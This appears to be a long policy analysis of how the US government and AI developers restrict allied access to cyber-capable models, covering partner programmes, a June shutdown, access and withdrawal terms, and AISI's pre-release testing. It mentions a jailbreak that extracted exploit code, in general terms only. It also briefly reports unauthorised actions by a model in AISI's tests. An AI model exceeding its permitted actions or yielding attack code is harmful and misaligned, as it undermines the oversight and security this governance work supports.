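| Country | Immediate for everyone based there | Highest, since nobody checks individual organisations | Equal treatment within a country, but a sharp line between countries |
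| Government agency | A dozen decisions could cover the G7 | Lower, though results have to go to others | Favours countries with a capable agency |
| Company | One review for each company | Depends on its owners and its security | Favours countries with large firms |
| Named team | One review for each team, with updates as staff change | Lowest | Favours organisations with their own security staff |

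A scheme can combine these units. It could use a country list to determine who may apply, grant membership to organisations, and let named teams use the model version with the fewest safeguards.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April. They included Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

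The US government influenced membership even then. Claims Journal (2026) reported on 5 May that the White House had opposed an Anthropic plan to widen access to the model. But officials approved more members that spring. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, after what it described as several weeks of working closely with the government, the security industry and its partners.

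Anthropic gave two criteria for choosing these organisations. First, a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners. Second, each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list, before getting access. The new group added organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many of its members were vendors whose software other organisations and governments rely on.

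A person familiar with the matter named 14 of the countries to the Financial Times, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Seven were EU members (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the others were Switzerland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and New Zealand. All but India and Switzerland were on the Diffusion Rule's list of allies and partners. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that the Indian members were a few undisclosed organisations. By choosing organisations rather than countries, Anthropic could include defenders that the Diffusion Rule's country test would have excluded.

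Wingrove and Metz put the number of firms with access at about 200 in early June. That is the sum of the original members and the new ones, so it may include organisations that had not yet passed Anthropic's security checks.

The June directive left at least some participants with access to Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, but not the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which Anthropic had invited. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported in early July that Anthropic and the administration continued to work on the expansion after Lutnick lifted the controls. On 28 July SonicWall (2026), a Californian security company, confirmed that it was a member and was testing Mythos 5, so the programme was running again for at least one American company. Public sources up to September do not show whether its overseas members had received Mythos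 5.

### Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with the company's mainline models. Daybreak Red offers specialised cyber models for more sensitive tasks, such as simulated attacks on a customer's network. Applicants have to share extended personal information, according to *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026).

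When OpenAI offered an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April, it vetted government applicants the same way as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

Daybreak can serve many organisations without OpenAI admitting each one. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names security and consulting firms that use the models on their clients' behalf, including France's Capgemini and Britain's NCC Group. Only the approved partner can access the model. A bank in Lyon could hire Capgemini to search its code for weaknesses, and OpenAI would need to vet only Capgemini. This is much quicker than vetting every bank in France, and fewer people handle the model. However, the bank depends on the consultant's prices and availability, and the consultant learns about the weaknesses of all its clients. If OpenAI or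 the US government removed Capgemini, all of its clients would lose the service at once.

In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources. Mboizi lists water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source software among the priorities. The initiative is global, so it could offset some of the advantage that large firms have elsewhere.

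OpenAI explains how security companies can apply to its partner programme, but it doesn't publish a standard that would let them judge their chances. A company submits a form, and OpenAI contacts it if its work is "a good fit". The two companies then build and check the product together before launching it. OpenAI warns that submitting the form guarantees neither membership nor access to a model.

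### The GPT-5.6 preview

Both companies had already involved the government in choosing partners, but officials had a much larger role in the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI limited the launch at the request of two White House bodies, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the president's science policy office. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

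The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that their participation "has been shared with the government". But according to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman had told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent officials a list and got feedback on it. OpenAI executives said they could not share details of how the White House was approving customers.

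Altman's memo is the better guide to what happened, because he wrote it to explain to his own staff why most customers would have to wait. A company that asked officials for feedback on a customer list two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown is unlikely to give access to a customer they have rejected.

OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week, including some international partners. Meanwhile, CAISI evaluated the model and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, according to a later Quartz report (2026). The wider launch followed on 9 July. OpenAI had objected from the start to making this procedure the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners".

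A list of 20 names is workable for a two-week preview. But if officials needed even one working day to examine each customer, they would take about nine months to review the 200 Glasswing members, and they might have to repeat the reviews for every new model.

### Selection moves to the White House

On 17 July two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the latest models. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) connects the change with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched that week to work with private companies on finding and fixing software flaws. One source said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving access to new models. The article also cites one person as saying that future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner.

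A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies choose whether to take part in testing. According to the official, companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

The executive order's text falls between these accounts. In the Federal Register version, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, but has no role in choosing who gets a model. A separate section lets developers "collaborate" with the government to select trusted partners. If CNBC's source is right, officials have expanded the clearinghouse's role beyond what the order describes.

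The official's denial is hard to accept in full, because in June Lutnick attached a list of permitted users to a letter and OpenAI submitted its customers for comment. But CNBC's evidence is about future models. Constantin (2026), retelling the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, goes further, stating that Glasswing and Daybreak lists "now require government approval". OpenAI did not mention any such approval when it announced its enlarged partner programme in August. Most likely, companies still run their programmes for models already on the market, while officials have a say over who gets a new one first.

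Applicants could not find out how officials use that influence. The framework behind the list remained unpublished, and in August Nolan reported that the public and much of the industry did not know who was on it. In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for publication. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large developers, because they had seen the rules and most open-source developers had not. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and described confusion outside the administration about the programme.

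Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned in June that officials could use this discretion against companies in conflict with the administration, though he still thought the order was a step in the right direction. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, preferred the order to the earlier informal approach, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Their qualified support is reasonable if the order leads to published rules, but two months of private lists suggest that it had not yet done so.

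The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised would-be partners that the US government might ask them to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration in return for membership. An American utility might accept that readily, but an Italian one could be telling a foreign government about unrepaired flaws in Italy's power grid.

### Whether any foreign partner is on the US list

The public record up to September 2026 does not show whether the US government has admitted any foreign government or foreign-headquartered company to its trusted-partner programme, because the list of partners is secret.

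Lutnick's June list was entirely American, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted. OpenAI said it planned to include international partners in the GPT-5.6 preview, but no public account confirms that any joined before the general launch. Axios' August reporting for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* did not establish whether foreign governments qualify, as the EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond.

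Foreign bodies have used restricted models through other channels. The overseas Glasswing members had Anthropic's approval, and many also had informal US consent. An EU spokesperson told Axios in July that the bloc had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber and was still seeking access to Mythos. AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that month, although no published source establishes that US officials had accepted it as a trusted partner. By late September, the White House wanted to review new models before AISI tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

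Cooperating with the US in other areas has not guaranteed allies access to its models. In June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while the administration was restricting their access to models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls so that everyone applies similar standards.

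### Could an applicant predict the answer?

A published criterion is useful only if applicants can predict the likely result before applying. A simple test is to have several lawyers independently apply the criterion to the facts of the same case. If they reach different answers, the criterion leaves the real decision to whoever reads the application.

The first is a network of 30 hospitals headquartered in Fukuoka, with no foreign owner. It treats three million patients a year and wants to search its record-keeping software for flaws. Under the Diffusion Rule's test for receiving weights, it could have predicted that its nationality would not be an obstacle, and then checked its data centre against the security standard. Glasswing's grounds for accepting partners are less clear. Three million patients is far below 100 million people, but Anthropic used the 100 million figure for "most" partners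 and had just added healthcare. The network would probably expect a refusal, and would have a better chance if it asked the company that makes its software to apply. It could also hire a Daybreak partner without becoming a member.

The hospital has no way to predict its chances of joining the White House list. It plausibly counts as critical infrastructure, but Trump's order contains no rule for choosing among foreign operators.

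The second applicant is a software company in Munich with 200 employees, wholly owned by an American firm on Lutnick's June list. The result under the Diffusion Rule is again clear. The company would have qualified because it and its parent are both headquartered in eligible countries. A sister company headquartered in Warsaw would have failed because Poland was not an eligible country.

Lutnick's letter is harder to apply, because the wording that Semafor quotes covers a listed organisation's employees but does not mention subsidiaries. If the Munich office were a branch of the American firm, the exemption would cover its staff as the firm's own employees. Because the office is a separate company, they work for an entity that may not be on the list. The engineers could therefore gain or lose access because of a company structure chosen for tax reasons, even though their work would be the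 same.

A more predictable criterion could have four parts:

1. The applicant and its ultimate parent are headquartered in countries on a published list.
2. It runs infrastructure that its own government has designated as critical, or it maintains software on which such infrastructure depends.
3. An approved auditor confirms that it meets a published security standard.
4. Membership covers the majority-owned subsidiaries that the applicant names, if they are also in listed countries and pass the audit.

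The hospital network could check the first two points against its own records and Japanese government documents, and pay for an audit before applying. The Munich company could rely on its parent's membership once the parent had named it and it had passed the audit. Both could predict that they would be approved. By making designations, the allied government would take over some of the work that US officials do now, though the US would have to trust Japan not to designate too generously.

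Officials could object that publishing the rule helps a hostile state set up a company that meets its criteria. They may also have intelligence that they can't share with an applicant, as the South Korean case suggests. The rule could therefore let them refuse an otherwise eligible organisation within 30 days, if they have evidence about that organisation and explain it in confidence to the allied government. Applicants with suspicious owners or customers would then be less sure of the outcome, but an ordinary hospital could still plan on being accepted.

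Limited capacity is harder to handle. If a developer has room for 20 partners and 500 qualify, an organization that qualifies still has little idea whether or when it will get access. The developer or the government would also have to publish the order in which it admits partners, which could be based on how many people depend on their systems. That would put a national grid operator ahead of the Fukuoka hospitals, but the hospitals would know roughly how long they had to wait.

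## Setting conditions of access and rules for withdrawing it

A hospital can be on a partner list without knowing what it may do with a model or how long it can count on having it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical one. It proposes defining access by principles that information-security specialists have used for decades: users get no more access than their task needs, the provider collects little data about them, and the access has an end date. For the hospital network in Fukuoka, that could mean letting twelve named engineers use a model for a year to search the network's own software.

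### Terms and checks

An access agreement has to turn those principles into verifiable duties. The provisions below would suit a hospital, bank or utility using a model with fewer safeguards than the public version.

| Term | Possible provision | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The partner names each user | Users sign in through their employer's system, and the developer compares the accounts with a monthly staff list |
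| Nationality | The partner screens its staff and reports only who passed | An auditor samples the screening files |
| Permitted uses | The partner searches its own systems, and others whose owners agree in writing | The developer compares requests with a register of those systems |
| Logging | The developer keeps requests and answers for 30 days | The auditor sends test requests and looks for them in the log |
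| Onward sharing | Findings can go to whoever has to fix the flaw, but logins go to nobody outside the named team | The developer looks for unusual locations and volumes of use |
| Security of the site | The partner meets a published standard that depends on what it holds | An inspector visits before first use and once a year |
| Incident reporting | The partner and the developer tell each other, and both governments, within 24 hours | The auditor compares security records with the reports |
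| Audit | An approved auditor reports every year and after any serious incident | Both governments receive the conclusions |

Permitted use is the hardest of these terms to check, because a request to find flaws in a piece of code looks the same whether the code's owner or a thief sends it. Anthropic therefore blocks ambiguous requests in the public version of Fable 5, along with many that are probably harmless. Cyber defenders need the less restricted version to make those requests, so for them the developer has to rely on the register and the logs.

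The logs are themselves a risk, because an attacker could use a month of a power company's requests to find its unrepaired flaws. The developer should therefore hold the logs, give US officials only the entries that bear on an incident, and send the partner's government a copy of those entries.

US officials were already worried about onward sharing in the South Korean case before June. A partner can also share access without meaning to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a model may be built into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents that staff, contractors and affiliates use. If a Japanese utility builds a restricted model into a maintenance tool and lets its suppliers log in, the suppliers also have access to the model. The agreement should require the utility to list such tools before connecting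 them to the model.

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it promised to tell US government officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to let them test the new safeguards. It made no similar promise to foreign partners, who would also want to know about jailbreaks. In return, a partner should report stolen logins and any unauthorised actions by the model, such as those AISI saw in its July tests.

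### Where the model runs

The developer's power to enforce these terms depends on who controls the computers that hold the weights.

| Arrangement | What the developer can still do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to servers in the United States | Change the filters, read the logs, and suspend one user or all of them | Control what a user does with an answer |
| Allied data centre that the developer operates | The same, as long as its own staff control the servers and the keys to the weights | Stop local authorities from entering the building or seizing the machines |
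| Weights that the partner holds and runs | Withhold updates and sue for breach of contract | Change the filters, see requests or recall the copy |

Hosting a model in Frankfurt can keep a German hospital's data and logs in Germany, but the developer still decides whether the service runs. Local hosting would have done little to protect the hospital from the decision in Washington on 12 June, because Anthropic's staff could have switched the model off in Frankfurt as easily as in Virginia.

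A British agency with its own copy of the weights would have been much safer from losing access. Lutnick's letter required a licence for exports, reexports and transfers, and an agency that keeps running a copy it already has is probably doing none of these. However, the agency would have missed later updates, including the classifier that Anthropic trained to block the Amazon technique. The United States would also have had no technical means of stopping the agency from running the model if the agency's building turned out to be insecure. This security risk is a reason to reserve weights for a few government bodies that can meet strict security conditions, like those BIS wrote into the Diffusion Rule, and to give hospitals and banks remote access.

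A compromise would be to put encrypted weights in an allied data centre and give the operator a key that expires after 14 days. If Washington ordered a cut-off, the model would run until the key expired, so the ally would have up to 14 days' notice that nobody could cancel by written order. The arrangement depends on hardware that stops the operator from copying the weights once they are decrypted, and researchers have broken protections of this kind.

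Commerce's American AI Exports Program, under which companies propose packages of American AI technology for foreign markets, could speed up hosting abroad. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists the criteria for choosing packages, which include end use, cybersecurity architecture and export-control risk. The International Trade Administration, which runs the programme within Commerce, says support for the chosen packages may include faster licence review. Faster review would shorten the wait for a licence if Commerce required one again, but would not remove the requirement.

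### Why a partial ban became a total one

In June, Lutnick barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. According to an older version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic normally knew a consumer's name, email address, phone number, payment details and location worked out from the internet connection, but did not ask for nationality.

Anthropic could not have complied with the order by blocking whole countries. *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, in the newsletter Privacy Pointers, noted that a developer can't tell whether a programmer in Texas is a US citizen or a visa holder. Blocking by country would have left that visa holder connected, in breach of the order, and cut off an American working in Paris.

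To obey the letter without a general shutdown, Anthropic would have needed several things in place beforehand:

1. Proof that each consumer was a US citizen or permanent resident. Driving licences would not do, because in most states they don't show citizenship and visa holders can get them, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* pointed out.
2. The same proof from business customers for everyone who used their accounts, including contractors.
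3. A way to attach the result to each request. If 40 programmers at a Texas company share one API key and three of them are on visas, Anthropic sees only the key.
4. A rule for software that sends requests by itself. The company could count such a request as coming from everyone who can read the answer.
5. Matching checks by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell the models through their own cloud services.
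6. An older model to answer anyone whose status was still unknown.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), hundreds of millions of people had access. No company could check that many people's documents in an evening. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, concluded that the directive required a compliance mechanism that did not exist.

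A partner network needs much less. Under Lutnick's letter of 26 June, Anthropic had to establish where a person worked but did not have to check their nationality. A developer that puts partners' accounts in a separate group with their own logins can keep that group's access open while shutting out everyone else. The partner can do any nationality screening itself, within European discrimination and data-protection law where that applies.

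Two accounts of what Anthropic changed afterwards are probably wrong. HSF Kramer presumed that the directive had led the company to add nationality to its privacy policy. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* stated that Fable 5 returned after Anthropic introduced "a nationality-verification regime". Anthropic's announcement of the return describes a new classifier and closer work with the government, but does not mention such a regime.

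Anthropic published the new policy on 8 June, four days before the directive, and it took effect on 8 July. The tracking site ConductAtlas compared the old and new texts and found a new category called "Verification Data". Anthropic may ask some users to prove their age or identity with a government document and a photograph or video of their face. The policy lists ID numbers and dates of birth as examples of what Anthropic collects from the document. It does not mention nationality, although a passport would show it.

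The checks grew out of a plan Anthropic announced in December 2025 to remove users under 18. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, they apply to a small subset of users whose accounts the company has flagged. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the changes to consumer accounts, excluding the business plans and developer platform that a hospital or grid operator would use. Under these published terms, Anthropic would still struggle to tell foreign users from American ones, and another order like the June directive would probably cause another general shutdown.

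### Notice, grounds, appeal and fallback

When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he kept the right to reimpose them. Spencer Fane found no criteria for doing so in Lutnick's letter, and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

The harm from a sudden cut-off depends on how the partner uses the model. A hospital that uses one to look for flaws in its records system falls behind on that work. A grid operator that relies on one to sort security alerts while its staff are away overnight could miss an attack. An agreement should therefore require partners to register any use that can't safely stop and to show that people or another system can take over.

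BIS has given exporters time to adjust before. When it restricted exports to 43 organisations, it let goods already in transit on 12 June continue under the old terms until 12 July, according to *Exports to 43 Entities Restricted* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This precedent only partly fits remote access, because a user with a month's notice can send thousands more requests, while the quantity of goods on a ship is fixed.

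American officials object to advance notice because, if someone has found a way to get attack code out of a model, every extra day gives attackers more of it, and announcing a closing date would encourage them to hurry. Officials also thought they had tried a gentler course. One told Axios that the company had declined to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). President Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware (*Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, 2026).

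The objection is convincing for anonymous accounts but weaker for a hospital when the developer can identify its twelve engineers and logs their requests, unless someone has stolen one of their logins. The June schedule also left time for a warning. Fortune (2026) reported that the Treasury Secretary heard about the jailbreak the day before Lutnick's letter, and users kept access to Fable 5 for more than four hours after the letter arrived. Officials could have called the other six G7 governments in that time.

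An agreement also has to define what counts as an emergency. After the shutdown, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could produce the same exploit, and fairly low on the second. It might score higher on effort, since by Anthropic's account it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A government tester should do the scoring, because a developer has a strong interest in a low score.

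A score of this kind can't measure whether American networks were ready for the model, which was the official's worry. An ally could accept that worry as a ground for a short suspension, but not an indefinite one. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If officials change their minds, they should have to explain what they have learned since the test.

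Appeals have to be quick to be useful. The shutdown lasted 18 days and ended before any reported ruling in Legion LegalTech's lawsuit. A developer could promise, as Microsoft has for its European cloud services, to fight a suspension order in court, but its customers would normally stay cut off during the case. A review between governments could finish in days. The United States is unlikely to let a foreign official overrule the Commerce Secretary on a security question, so the reviewers would only advise him.

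As a fallback, partners could use an older model from the same company, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout June. Greenberg Traurig cautions that a customer may have to check data-handling rules, validation procedures and industry regulations before it switches, so a hospital, for example, should do that work in advance. A second American supplier offers less protection than it seems to, since OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to selected partners while Fable 5 was still unavailable. A partner with essential systems should also keep an open-weight model on its own computers. RUSI found that some open-weight models were approaching the best closed models on cyber tests, although the closed models were still better at the hardest exploits.

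### A sample withdrawal clause

The clause below is written for Commerce to include in the rule or letter that exempts partners from licensing. It would have little force in a private contract, because the developer would obey Commerce over the contract.

1. Separate accounts. The developer keeps partners' accounts apart from all others, so that it can leave them running when it suspends the public service.
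2. Ordinary withdrawal. Commerce gives the partner and its government 90 days' written notice, with reasons.
3. Breach. If a partner breaks the agreement, Commerce describes the breach in writing and allows 10 days to correct it. The developer may suspend the users involved at once.
4. Emergency. Commerce may suspend access without this notice if the Secretary certifies in writing that continued use poses an immediate and serious security risk, and that a new filter or a narrower suspension would not contain it in time. Commerce telephones the partner's government within one hour of first asking the developer to stop the service, whether it asks by letter or in any other way.
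5. Essential services. Hospitals, power grids and similar services that both governments have registered keep access for 24 hours after the call, for their registered uses only. Commerce may end this period early if it has evidence that someone has compromised the partner's accounts.
6. Grounds. Within 24 hours of the call, Commerce gives the partner's government its evidence, in classified form if necessary, and explains what has changed since US officials last tested the model.
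7. Review. The partner's government may ask for a review within 3 days of receiving the evidence. One official from each government and an expert whom both accept report within 7 days. The Secretary decides within 2 more.
8. End date. The suspension ends 14 days after the call. The Secretary may renew it once, for 14 days, with new written reasons.
9. Fallback. The developer moves the partner to an agreed older model within one hour of the cut-off. The partner rehearses the move every three months.

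### The clause on 12 June

Suppose the Fukuoka hospital network had registered its use of Fable 5 under this clause. Tokyo is 13 hours ahead of Washington in June.

| Washington time | What happened | What the clause would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials told Anthropic to take the models down within 90 minutes, according to a source at the company | A call to the Japanese government by 2 p.m., which is 3 a.m. on Saturday in Tokyo |
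| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The letter arrived, without details of the threat | A signed certificate from Lutnick |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lost Fable 5 | The hospitals' accounts stay on |
| 13 June, 2 p.m. | Both models were off | The evidence is due, and the hospitals move to Opus 4.8 by 3 p.m. |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted American organisations, for Mythos 5 only | The suspension ends unless Lutnick renews it |
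| 30 June | Lutnick lifted the controls | If he had renewed the suspension, it could have lasted until 10 July |

The hospitals would have had all of Saturday, Japanese time, to finish urgent work and hand over to staff or the older model. The Japanese government would have needed someone on duty to take a call at three in the morning. If the clause had applied only to written orders, Commerce could have waited until 6:21 p.m. to call, more than five hours after it first told Anthropic to stop.

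The extra day would probably have done no harm in June, since other models could reproduce the exploit. It would be riskier after a universal jailbreak, when an attacker who had stolen an engineer's login unnoticed could extract a lot of attack code in 24 hours. The limit to registered uses reduces that risk, but the United States would have to accept the remaining risk to keep an ally's hospitals running.

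Lutnick could probably have signed the certificate on 12 June. Anthropic had declined to pause, and he could have argued that no narrower step was available that evening. However, a US official soon told the Financial Times that a patch might resolve the matter, according to The Irish Times. Commerce could probably have produced its evidence too. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global reported.

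Renewal on 26 June would have been much harder to justify, because that day Lutnick wrote that safeguards were good enough for more than 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions. He would have had to explain to the Japanese government why its hospitals could not use the safer version.

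## Deciding which government tests a model first

The Fukuoka hospitals would use a model after its developer had released it. A government testing body such as AISI needs the model earlier, while the developer can still fix what the testers find. A scheme for allies has to provide both kinds of access, because a country can have one without the other. In July 2026 AISI was testing Mythos 5, although Anthropic had restored the model only to approved American organisations, so a British government laboratory could study the model but a British bank could not use it to search its own code.

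A small team can test a model in a few weeks, after which its access can end. The team may need things that ordinary customers don't get, such as a version with fewer safeguards or a view of the model's reasoning. A bank needs access for much longer and cares more about being cut off.

### What AISI and CAISI do

The British government set up AISI in November 2023. Its staff measure what new models can do and try to break their safeguards. In one type of test, a model tries to break into a simulated network called a cyber range. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

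Developers give AISI their models voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and that only legislation could change that. They credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic included AISI's findings on Mythos 5 in the June system card, the document that describes a new model's tests.

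CAISI also tests models under agreements with developers. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before President Trump's June executive order. It also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release and to do related research. A spokesperson described the revised agreements as memoranda of understanding.

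CAISI and AISI both formally depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which can also require an export licence for a model, so a developer that refused CAISI would have to consider how Commerce might respond. Britain has no comparable power over an American company. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a developer might then release the model there later or not at all.

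### The withholding of Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again a single model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) that they had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before the launch. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) writes that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, and cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations had received the model.

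METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was one American tester with access to Mythos 5.1. It used the model for 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible, to assess how well the model could do AI research (METR, 2026).

AISI could presumably still test Fable 5.1 from 1 September, since Anthropic had put it on general sale. But it lost the chance to report flaws before the launch, and it lost access to the version with fewer safeguards.

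Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes this announcement, but Anthropic was describing who could use the model after release. It gave no public reason for keeping the model from a government tester before then.

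People who spoke to the Financial Times said the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). In public, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

### The White House request

The US government's role became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also helped limit the GPT-5.6 launch in June. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan.

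Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official also told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The companies' nationality explains why Washington could make the request, but it is not a security reason for the US to test first.

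It is unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but those models came out on 22 September, two days before the Politico story. The request could have affected their pre-release testing only if officials made it before the launch.

The same uncertainty affects Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House ordered companies in September to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released that model on 1 September, so any such order must have reached the company by then. Jones reported that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra that week, although OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability as "critical". If the policy covered every frontier model, US agencies may have finished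 testing Astra sooner.

Anthropic probably withheld Mythos 5.1 because of an earlier version of the request. It was still discussing foreign users with the government, and it had seen in June what Commerce could do. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed, and the company declined to comment.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, led the British effort to change the policy, mostly in private.

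### The reversal and Mythos 5.2

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Developers could again give models to AISI before release without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Butcher's summary of the Telegraph report credits Narayan's lobbying for the reversal and also names Google DeepMind among the companies covered. Neither account mentions a written agreement.

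Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted longer for Anthropic's models, since 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal.

AISI has since tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which was released on 9 November. The model's system card has a section on AISI's tests, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is better evidence of restored access than the Telegraph story because it shows that Anthropic acted on the change. By early December, there was still no public report that AISI had received Mythos 5.1, which it would now have little use for except as a comparison.

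AISI may have had less time with Mythos 5.2 than METR did. METR's summary of its evaluation (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, 47 days before the release and one day before the Politico story. METR, an American nonprofit, therefore had an early version of the model at about the time US officials were asking Anthropic to keep new models from AISI, a British government body. If AISI got the model only after the reversal, it had at most 29 days before the release.

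User access has been handled separately. Anthropic invited organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through its expanded verification programmes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The October reversal concerned testing, so it did not entitle a British bank to a place in either programme.

### Whether the United States should go first

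The American argument is strongest for models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Suppose such a model finds a flaw in a program that runs on both American and British government computers. Until the program's maker issues a patch, anyone who learns of the flaw could exploit or leak it. US officials would reasonably prefer to fix their own systems before a foreign government, even a friendly one, can search for the same flaw.

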